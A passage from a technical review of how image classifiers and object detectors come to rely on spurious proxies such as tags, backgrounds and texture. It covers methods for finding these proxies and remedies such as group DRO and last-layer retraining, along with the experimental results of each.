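Nobody noticed this while looking through heat maps for all 20 categories by hand. It was found with *spectral relevance analysis*, which shrinks the heat maps to a common size, groups similar ones automatically and presents the groups to a person. The older classifier's horse pictures fell into four groups: one centred on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. The method needs access to the classifier's internals and a person who can judge whether a group makes sense.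 It works best when the proxy occupies a similar place in many pictures, as a tag or a border does.

### Heat maps for boxes

A box detector returns many boxes with labels, so a single score is not enough to explain. D-RISE, which Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced, explains one box at a time and needs only the detector's output:

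1. Choose a box and a label to explain.
2. Hide random parts of the picture, about half of it, and run the detector again.
3. Find the new box most similar to the chosen one. Similarity is the overlap (IoU) multiplied by the similarity of the category probabilities and, if the detector reports one, by its confidence that the box contains any object.
4. Repeat this with 5,000 random masks, and add up the masks, each weighted by its similarity.

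Areas that were usually visible when the detection persisted get high values. On the hardware of the time, the method took about 70 seconds per picture for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN. The chosen box doesn't have to come from the detector, so the method can also examine missed objects. When the detector missed a backpack, the map highlighted its straps, which suggests that the network had picked up relevant features but not turned them into a detection.

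Petsiuk and colleagues tested whether D-RISE can expose a proxy by planting one in the training images. They drew a blue dot at the top left corner of the box around every fire hydrant, put a similar mark on stop signs, and trained YOLOv3. On unmarked test images, AP was 11% lower for hydrants and 13% lower for stop signs, with no loss for other categories. The detector had therefore still learned a lot about hydrants besides the dot. But when they moved the dot onto empty background, the detector could report a hydrant there, and the D-RISE saliency map correctly highlighted the dot. The average map over all detected hydrants also clearly highlighted the top left corner of the box.

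In ordinary COCO detectors, average maps showed that the taps above a sink help the detectors find it, although the taps lie outside the sink's bounding box. Grouping the maps by similarity, as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done, revealed nothing as strange as the copyright tag.

### What if nobody suspects the proxy?

In the dot experiment, the researchers knew what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues argue that heat maps often fail when researchers don't know this. They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, to grade X-rays of knees, and to recognise breeds of dog. In some training sets, one category always came with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They used the spurious score to confirm which networks relied on the added feature.

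They then compared heat maps from four methods with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A similarity of 1 means that the two maps are identical, and Adebayo and colleagues consider anything above 0.75 high. All the images in this comparison contained the tag, but only some of the networks used it:

| Heat-map method | Bone age, tag used | Bone age, tag not used | Dogs, tag used | Dogs, tag not used |
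|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dogs, the maps highlighted the tag about as strongly whether or not the network relied on it. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut until someone edits the tag and measures the effect. The maps may have highlighted the tag in both cases because some heat-map methods respond to conspicuous edges regardless of what the network has learned. Petsiuk and colleagues checked D-RISE for this fault by replacing the detector's weights with random ones. The maps became unintelligible, as they should if they depend on what the detector has learned.

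Adebayo and colleagues also looked at images without the tag, which someone unaware of it might happen to inspect. For bone age, three of the four methods gave maps that were only weakly similar (0.35 to 0.39) between networks that relied on the tag and networks that didn't. The maps differed, but a person with only one network has nothing to compare them with, and a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the image. With the blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew about it.

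A study with 200 people tested how this works in practice. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, and only some of them received a warning about possible proxies. These are the median ratings for a classifier that relied on one:

| Explanation provided | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
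| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Only the people who had both a warning and the concept test rejected the classifier. That test measures how much a prediction depends on a feature the user defines in advance, so it also requires the user to suspect a particular feature. The heat maps may have helped slightly. People who saw them without a warning rated a sound classifier 4 and the faulty one 3, but a rating of 3 would not have kept the faulty classifier out of use.

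The objection is strongest against looking at a few maps from ordinary images. It is weaker against grouping the maps of an entire dataset, because the tagged images are then included. Grouping maps this way revealed the blue strips around the aeroplanes. The objection applies fully to proxies that have no visible outline, such as blur.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations often contain the information needed to detect a proxy, but people can't see it. For each of three planted proxies, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a separate classifier to tell the two kinds apart from their explanations, and tested it on new networks. Using heat maps, it was right 72–83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On images that belonged to the affected category but lacked the proxy,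 it was right 84–90% of the time. However, the images showed simple shapes, and the classifier had to be trained on networks with the same proxy it was meant to detect. Its output also shows only whether a network has a problem, without identifying the proxy.

### Borrowing a simpler network

Another way to find possible proxies is to study a network whose workings are easier to follow. *Patch Shortcuts* (Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues, 2021) used a BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches, to examine a ResNet-50 that detects whether a driving scene contains a car. The ResNet-50 was 97.5% accurate, and a BagNet trained on the same pictures reached 97.0%.

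The BagNet gives a score for every patch of 17 by 17 pixels. The researchers selected the 1% of patches with the most evidence for "car", then used pixel-by-pixel labels to discard those that showed part of a car. The remaining patches included rubbish bins, kerbs and pieces of buildings. They copied each of these patches to 198 positions in the picture it came from and ran the ResNet-50 on the results. For pictures without a car, the false positive rate rose from 10% to 20%.

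Pasting any patch creates edges, so they ran controls as well. The table gives the average number of positions, out of 198, at which a pasted patch made the ResNet-50 report a car:

| Pasted patch | Positions with a false report |
|---|---|
| Selected with the BagNet | 20.6 |
| Random patch without a car | 11.9 |
| Selected patch, replaced by its average colour | 8.0 |
| Selected patch, pixels shuffled | 5.3 |

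The content of the selected patches matters, but random patches had more than half as much effect as the selected ones. Position matters too. Patches in the lower part of the picture, where cars usually appear, caused most of the errors, and patches above the road had almost no effect.

The method doesn't need access to the internals of the network under test, which makes it useful for commercial products. But it requires the training images and detailed labels, which the makers of such products rarely publish. It also finds only what the BagNet has learned, so it would miss a proxy larger than the patches, such as the general layout of a street.

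### Following the gradients

Vitry and colleagues look for proxies in a network's mistakes, without using group labels. Suppose a network classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird. The bird's features are in the picture, so the network probably made the mistake because there was no water. An adjustment to the network's internal features that corrected the mistake should therefore add "water".

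They first cut patches from the images that the network assigns to a category and break down its response to them into about ten recurring patterns, which they call concepts. One might respond to feathers and another to waves. For each misclassified image, they then use the gradient of the loss to shift the features in the direction that would correct the answer, while the weights stay the same. Finally, they record which concepts the shift switches on or off. A concept's score for a category is

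S = ½ · (E_missed + E_false)

where E_missed is the share of missed examples in which the shift switches the concept on, minus the share in which it switches it off. E_false is the reverse for images wrongly assigned to the category. If correcting 40 missed waterbirds switches "waves" on in 32 cases, and correcting 20 false waterbirds switches it off in 12, the score is ½ · (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.7. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts that score above 0.55.

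On Waterbirds, the flagged concepts mostly showed vegetation for landbirds and open water for waterbirds. On CelebA they showed things like hair length, lips and eye make-up, which are only loosely connected with the labelled proxy, gender. To check that the networks relied on these concepts, the researchers removed them from the features during testing and compared the result with removing the same number at random:

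| Dataset | Concepts removed | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | None | 82.1% | 45.9% |
| Waterbirds | Flagged | 86.4% | 63.8% |
| Waterbirds | Random | 84.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | None | 95.3% | 43.4% |
| CelebA | Flagged | 94.9% | 53.8% |
| CelebA | Random | 94.1% | 45.4% |

The Waterbirds result is convincing. The CelebA result is less so, because the results of random removal varied so much that their average could easily have been as high as the figure for the flagged concepts.

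The method needs access to the network's features and a supply of labelled mistakes, but a network that relies on a proxy makes few mistakes on images like its training data. A concept built from patches also cannot easily capture a cue spread over the whole picture, which may be why gender never appeared as a single concept. The method also gives false alarms. On coloured digits, it flagged an average of one or two concepts even in networks trained without any link between colour and label, and removing those concepts made the networks perform worse.

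### Searching billions of pictures

All these methods work with images that someone has already collected. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) instead searches ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of pictures from the web, for those in which a *vision-language model* reports an object that isn't there. Such models answer written questions about pictures.

For each object, such as a leopard, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that don't contain the object but might lead the model under test to report it. In a second version of the method, an image generator turns the descriptions into pictures and adjusts them until the model under test answers "yes" when asked if it can see a leopard, while a separate object detector finds none. The search then retrieves 20 real pictures similar to each description or generated picture. It keeps those in which the model reports a leopard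 but the detector finds none, looks for more pictures like them, and sorts the results into groups. A large group suggests that the error is systematic rather than limited to one unusual picture.

For 380 kinds of object and three models, Augustin and colleagues found more than 19,000 groups with about 950,000 pictures in total. They checked 3,800 of the pictures by hand and found that the object was actually present in 5.2% and that another 7.8% were ambiguous, so most of the errors are real.

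Many of the pictures also fooled models that had played no part in the search. The average share that did so ranged from 11% for Llama 3.2-VL to 60% for a model built on CLIP's image encoder. Replacing that encoder with SigLIP, while keeping the same language model, lowered the share to 43%. Part of this drop comes from a weaker general tendency to say "yes", since the SigLIP version also recognised fewer of the objects that were present (77%, compared with 83%). The share was almost the same for the smaller Qwen2-VL (19%) and the larger one (18%), whose language model is ten times as large. All these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current ones make such mistakes.

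The search needs no labels and no prior guess about what the proxy is. The version that starts from written descriptions needs only the model's answers, so it could also test a leopard detector. But, like the cleaning with YOLOE, the search discards any picture that also fools the detector used to confirm that the object is absent.

Finding a group of pictures that a model gets wrong doesn't explain the error. One group of errors for "leopard" consists of pictures of beads. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate beads with leopards from "leopard beads", which have a leopard pattern, although the beads in these pictures don't. To find the cause, someone would have to change the beads' colour, shape and arrangement one at a time.

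## Which remedies work, and at what cost?

To counter a suspected proxy, people can change the training images, the loss, the network's last layer or the part of the image the network receives. Most of these remedies raise accuracy on images where the proxy misleads and lower it a little on ordinary images, where the proxy was helping. Nearly all the evidence comes from classifiers. The evidence for box detectors comes mainly from adding training images. For example, adding images of look-alikes cut YOLOv10's false detections by 84% and lowered its mAP by about one point.

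### Collecting exceptions, or making them

The most direct remedy is to add images in which the proxy appears without the category, or the category without the proxy. Suppose the presence of pasture correctly indicates whether there is a cow in 9,500 of 10,000 training images, and the other 500 are exceptions. Making the pasture uninformative would require finding another 9,000 exceptions, or discarding 9,000 ordinary images and training on the remaining 1,000. Full balance may not be necessary, but even a few hundred photographs of cows on beaches are hard to find. *Background replacement* creates exceptions artificially by cutting out the object and pasting it into another scene.

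This helped in *ContextShift*, where every set of altered images that Zlotnikov and colleagues added to COCO reduced YOLO26's missed detections, by 9–21%. Behbahani, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection*, got the opposite result with YOLOv8n, a small box detector meant for a camera on a recycling bin. They had 148 photographs of glass, metal, paper and plastic items, and used 86 for training and 31 for testing. They also had about 100 pictures of other items on plain backgrounds, from which they made further images. The table shows the mean over four training runs, with an interval that reflects only the variation between runs:

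| Added to the 86 photographs | Images added | mAP (IoU 0.5) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.691 | 0.665–0.722 |
| Objects on plain backgrounds | 97 | 0.680 | 0.644–0.724 |
| The same objects in new scenes | 100 | 0.560 | 0.499–0.619 |
| Objects in new scenes, with a pasted hand | 100 | 0.594 | 0.498–0.698 |
| Everything, including altered copies | 695 | 0.487 | 0.438–0.537 |

Pictures of the objects on plain backgrounds did little harm, so the damage seems to come from the new scenes or the pasting, not the objects. Behbahani and colleagues suspected that the lack of hands was to blame, because every real photograph shows someone holding the item. Pasting in hands and forearms raised the mean by only 0.034, and a single run accounted for much of that. An earlier version of this test showed a gain of 0.088, but the researchers discarded it because two of its six hands came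 from test photographs. The pictures on plain backgrounds had no hands either, which also suggests that missing hands were not the main problem.

Altered images helped in *ContextShift* but hurt in the campus study. They made up less than a tenth of the training set in *ContextShift* and more than half in the campus study. The proportion is probably not the whole explanation, since adding only about 22 images from the full pool lowered the campus score to 0.633. The source of the objects may matter more. The altered COCO images reused objects from the detector's own training photographs, while the campus images showed different items, of unknown origin, in scenes unlike those at the bin. The measurements may also contribute, since extra false detections lower the campus score but may not lower the AP reported for *ContextShift*, which may actually be recall.

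The campus test also includes only photographs of hand-held items in their usual surroundings, so the detector could have learned to rely less on the background and still scored worse. A better test of the remedy would paste campus items, with the hands holding them, into other campus scenes and measure the detector's performance on both ordinary and unusual photographs.

### Training on a subset

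Discarding ordinary images is easy if someone has labelled the proxy in each one. Without those labels, a network's mistakes can help identify which images to keep. A network that relies on water to recognise waterbirds misclassifies those on land, so the hardest images should include many such exceptions.

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested this on ten classification datasets. One of their measures of difficulty is the distance between the network's probabilities and the correct answer. With two categories, an image whose correct label gets a probability of 0.95 scores 0.07, and one whose correct label gets 0.1 scores 1.27. They kept 40% of the images and trained a new network on them. These are some of the worst-group accuracies:

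| Dataset | Random images | Hardest images | Easiest images | Groups balanced using labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 62.0% | 87.2% | 0.0% | 84.4% |
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 71.1% |

On Waterbirds, choosing the hardest images, which requires no group labels, gained 16 points over a random choice. On CelebA, the same method lost 21 points, and choosing the easiest images worked best. Without group labels, a practitioner cannot tell in advance whether choosing the hardest images will help or hurt.

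The size of the subset also matters. When Dharmasiri and colleagues kept only a few per cent of the images, the hardest ones still had the weakest link between proxy and category, but networks trained on them did worse on the exceptions than networks trained on random images. Very hard images include mislabelled and highly unusual ones, from which a network learns little about the category. Even in subsets with balanced groups, choosing the hardest images within each group worked no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. Removing the statistical link is therefore not enough if the remaining images are poor examples.

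### Giving the worst group more weight

Instead of removing images, one can change how much they count. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) replaces the average loss over all images with the largest average loss of any group:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ denotes the network's weights and L_g the average loss in group g. Switching abruptly between groups would make training unstable, so the algorithm in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* gives each group a share q_g of the total weight and adjusts the shares gradually. At each step it multiplies q_g by exp(η · L_g), where η is a step size, and rescales the shares to sum to 1.

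Suppose there are two groups, cows on pasture with a loss of 0.1 and cows on beaches with a loss of 2. Both start with a share of 0.5, and η is 0.5:

- pasture: 0.5 × exp(0.05) = 0.526
- beach: 0.5 × exp(1) = 1.359

Dividing by the sum, 1.885, gives shares of 0.28 for pasture and 0.72 for beach. The network then takes an ordinary gradient step on 0.28 times the pasture loss plus 0.72 times the beach loss. If 5% of the cows stood on beaches, ordinary training would give the beach loss a share of only 0.05. Once the two losses are equal, both shares grow by the same factor, so dividing by their sum returns them to their previous values.

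This works only if the network still makes errors in training. A large network can memorise the few cows on beaches, which brings the loss of both groups to nearly zero and leaves group DRO with nothing to correct. The researchers therefore also tried a much stronger *L2 penalty*, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss and so makes memorising harder. They raised the usual multiple 10,000-fold for Waterbirds and 1,000-fold for CelebA. These are the test accuracies of ResNet-50 classifiers:

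| Dataset and penalty | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, usual | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |

On CelebA, group DRO made no difference to worst-group accuracy with the usual penalty but more than doubled it with a strong one. Without group DRO, the strong penalty lowered worst-group accuracy, because a network that can no longer fit every image loses accuracy on the rare ones first. Stopping training early had a similar effect to the strong penalty.

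Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. To allow for this, the researchers added C/√n to the loss of a group with n images. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest Waterbirds group (56 images) and 0.03 to that of the largest (3,498 images). The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Much of the benefit comes from sampling every group with equal probability during training. With each method tuned separately, equal sampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training. On CelebA the figures were 83.3%, 88.9% and 47.8%.

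The main burden of group-based remedies is labelling, because someone must record the proxy as well as the category for every training image. The number of groups also doubles with each yes-or-no proxy, so two categories and five proxies make 64 groups, some of which may be empty. In a box detector, each object would need its own group label, since the same photograph can show one cow on grass and another on a road.

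### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a cheaper method:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way, on the ordinary images.
2. Discard its classification head and freeze everything else.
3. Run a small set of images with equally large groups through the frozen network and record the features.
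4. Train a new head on those features, with a penalty that drives unhelpful weights to zero.

The last step is only logistic regression, so it takes minutes even for large datasets. It needs group labels for the small set but not for the original training images. Kirichenko and colleagues averaged the heads from ten random balanced subsets, and compared the result with other methods:

| Method | Group labels used for | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
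|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 98.1% | 74.9% | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Tuning | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| New last layer | A small balanced set | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |

The new last layer lowers average accuracy by about 4 points on both Waterbirds and CelebA, but raises accuracy on the worst group by 18 points in Waterbirds and 41 in CelebA. Just Train Twice uses a first network to find difficult images and gives them more weight when training a second network.

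Such gains are hard to compare across papers. Ordinary training reaches a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% on Waterbirds here, but only 60.0% in the group DRO experiment with the usual penalty, although both used ResNet-50. A method's gain can therefore look about 15 points larger just because its baseline was weaker. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* finds that researchers rarely compare their methods with similar ones, partly because they use different names for the same problem.

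The success of the new head means that the frozen features already contain what the network needs to recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing ordinary networks on birds against plain grey:

| Training images in which background and bird match | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, plain grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
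| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any exceptions recognised the birds almost as well as the other networks did once the misleading background was removed. Its head gave the background too much weight, but its features for birds were good.

These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have kept features they would not have learned from Waterbirds alone. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit on top and a harder picture below. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new head could classify the harder picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. At 100%, this still worked when the lower picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but it appears to have worked less well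 for photographs of cars and trucks. Networks thus often learn the intended feature without using it, but a strong enough proxy can prevent them from learning it well.

Retraining only the head also has less effect on the preference for texture. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the head of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet. The shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, far short of the 81.4% from retraining the whole network, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Mixing in ordinary pictures reduced the drop in accuracy to 1.5 points but also lowered the shape bias to 30.6%.

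Kirichenko and colleagues also measured the shape bias of the network behind the best box detector in the Tübingen experiment. The network had trained partly on stylised images, but its shape bias was 20.5%, slightly below that of an ordinary network. A preference for shape over texture, as this test measures it, therefore does not explain the box detector's improvement. They suggest that the network had learned better shape features but that its last layer, which researchers replace when they build a box detector, still favoured texture.

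### Encouraging the use of shape

Stylised training makes texture useless as a cue, which is a drawback when texture helps define the category. A lemon and an orange are hard to tell apart by shape. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, tried to make classifiers use both shape and texture. They combined pairs of training images by style transfer and labelled each result with both categories, so a picture with the shape of a chimpanzee and the texture of a lemon was labelled 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. The network trained on these pictures alongside the originals.

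Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures rose slightly, from 76.4% to 76.9% for ResNet-50 and from 78.6% to 79.8% for the larger ResNet-152. Training ResNet-152 for twice as long, which takes about as much compute, reached 79.1% without any mixed pictures. Accuracy on stylised pictures rose more, from 11.3% to 22.4%. A ResNet-50 trained only on stylised pictures reaches 56.2% on them but falls to 60.2% on ordinary ones. Training with two labels avoids that loss, but the network still misclassifies most stylised pictures.

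*Max-pool dilation* changes the network rather than the images. An ordinary 3-by-3 pooling window takes the largest of nine neighbouring values. With a dilation of 2, it leaves a gap between the values, so the same nine cover an area of 5 by 5. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, made this change in a pretrained ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, and trained only a new last layer. They expected the wider view to favour shape. They also scored each dataset by how similar its pictures remained after a filter had smoothed away fine texture, and recommended the method for scores above 0.8:

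| Dataset | Similarity after smoothing | Ordinary pooling | Dilated pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.999 | 54.5% | 53.6% |
| Silhouettes | 0.989 | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| Anime faces | 0.821 | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| Traffic signs | 0.810 | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| Textures | 0.709 | 46.6% | 42.9% |
| Dog breeds | 0.699 | 71.5% | 58.7% |

Accuracy rose on only two of the four datasets for which the rule recommends the method, and by less than 2 points. On dog breeds it fell by 12.8 points. Sawada and colleagues attribute such losses to the network using texture less, but the frozen filters after the pooling step also received inputs unlike those they were trained on, which could lower accuracy on its own. No test put shape and texture in conflict, so the results don't show that the network came to rely more on shape than on texture.

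### Is context a mistake or evidence?

These methods remove some useful information. A blurred animal on a lead beside a person is probably a dog, and a mushroom's surroundings help to identify its species. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, argue against treating every link between an object and its background as spurious. They cite an experiment in which a background-only classifier recognised nearly 75% of the ImageNet pictures that an object-only classifier got wrong.

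Ignoring the context improves overall accuracy only if the context is misleading often enough. Suppose one classifier uses the context and is right on 99% of ordinary images and 70% of exceptions, where the context is misleading, while another ignores it and is right on 94% of both. The first is more accurate overall if exceptions make up less than about 17% of the images. The choice also depends on which errors matter most, since an error on a rare exception could mean missing disease in an untreated patient.

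Janouskova and colleagues try to avoid the choice by classifying the object and the whole picture separately. A general-purpose detector, OWLv2, proposes boxes and gives each an *objectness* score w, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object. A classifier then labels the contents of each box with confidence p, and the method keeps the box with the highest w × p. The method also classifies the whole picture, multiplies that confidence by the highest objectness score of any box, and returns whichever of the two labels has the larger product.

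Two examples with CLIP show how comparing its predictions for a tight crop and the whole picture can help. CLIP labelled a crop of a car as a plug with 46% confidence, but correctly labelled the car in the whole picture with 80% confidence. It correctly labelled a crop of an apple with 99% confidence, but called it a tennis ball with 89% confidence when the background was included. If the objectness scores are equal, choosing the label with the higher confidence gives the right answer in both cases.

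The table shows results for ConvNeXt V2-Tiny, a modern convolutional classifier. ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier networks got wrong, and Hard ImageNet contains categories with strong links to their backgrounds. For the fungi, the researchers trained the object classifier on crops:

| Test images | Whole picture | Central crop | Object only | Object and whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
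| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.9% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% |
| Fungi | 47.6% | – | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 76.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 37.5% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 13.8% | 30.0% | 25.6% |

Combining the whole-picture and object-only answers was at least as accurate as using the whole picture alone on all six datasets, and gained 15 points on ImageNet-A. The gain on ImageNet-A was smaller than with the object-only answer, because a confident mistake about the whole picture can still override a correct object-only answer.

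The central crop is a useful control because it enlarges the middle of the picture without looking for an object. It achieved nearly the whole gain on ObjectNet and most of the gain on rare backgrounds, so finding the object added little on those two datasets. Finding the object made a large difference only on ImageNet-A. Part of the combined method's gain may also come from using two predictions instead of one.

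The losses from using the object alone also have more than one cause. On Hard ImageNet, the detector often picked the wrong region. Accuracy improved when the researchers gave it the category to look for, so ignoring context does not explain all of the 4.9-point loss. The 2.6-point loss on fungi may have the same two causes. The method includes a detector, but the researchers scored it only on classification. It also needs more computation, because the classifier must process several crops of each picture.

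### When removing one proxy exposes another

Most tests of these methods contain a single known proxy. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. Each image shows a car pasted onto a street or country background, with another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, to its right. The task is to tell city cars, such as saloons and hatchbacks, from country ones, such as trucks and vans. In training, the background and the extra object each match the car's category 95% of the time, independently, so both match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. Li and colleagues found that many methods, including some designed to combat shortcuts, reduced reliance on one proxy but increased it on the other.

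They also found a proxy in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often with the name of a carton factory. Adding a similar watermark to all the test pictures lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 percentage points. For a network trained on stylised images, accuracy on cartons rose by 52 points, which suggests that relying less on texture made the network rely more on the watermark. The evidence is thin, however, because ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per category, so the extra 12 points amount to six cartons. The watermark also reduced this network's overall accuracy by less, 17.3 points instead of 26.7. CutMix, a general augmentation that pastes pieces of one training picture into another, did better on every measure. It cut the rise on cartons to 22 points and the overall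 loss to 14.8, and raised accuracy without the watermark to 78.5%.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how removing one proxy can make some images harder even if the network relies on the other no more than before. In Alavi's linear model, the car and each proxy add a fixed amount of evidence if they support the correct label and subtract it if they oppose it. The answer is right if the total is above zero. Suppose the car contributes 1.5 and each proxy 2:

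| Image | Both proxies used | Extra object ignored | Both ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both proxies match | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Only the background misleads | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Only the extra object misleads | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Both mislead | −2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

When the network stops using the extra object, it begins to fail on cars with a misleading background, because the object had been offsetting the background. Its weight on the background has not changed, so a wider accuracy gap for one proxy doesn't prove that the network relies on that proxy more. The lowest total rises from −2.5 to −0.5 and then to 1.5 as the remedy covers more proxies, and Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy never falls in this model as coverage grows. Covering every proxy isn't always necessary. If the car contributed 2.5, ignoring one proxy would be enough to get every group right.

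Networks trained on real images behaved similarly. On UrbanCars, edits that changed both proxies raised a classifier's worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1% and lowered its accuracy on images like the training data only from 98.5% to 97.3%. Those edits were exact, because the researcher could rebuild each image from its parts. When generative models proposed and made the edits, the method still beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks, but by less than with exact edits.

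Automatic editing can also do harm if it changes the object as well as the background. An edit that turns a truck into a saloon but keeps the label "country" trains the network to rely less on the car. In a simulation with a linear classifier and otherwise perfect data, one such error among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Penalising large weights and covering more of the proxies each made the classifier more tolerant of such errors. Alavi therefore recommends that a person check a random sample of the accepted edits before training on them.
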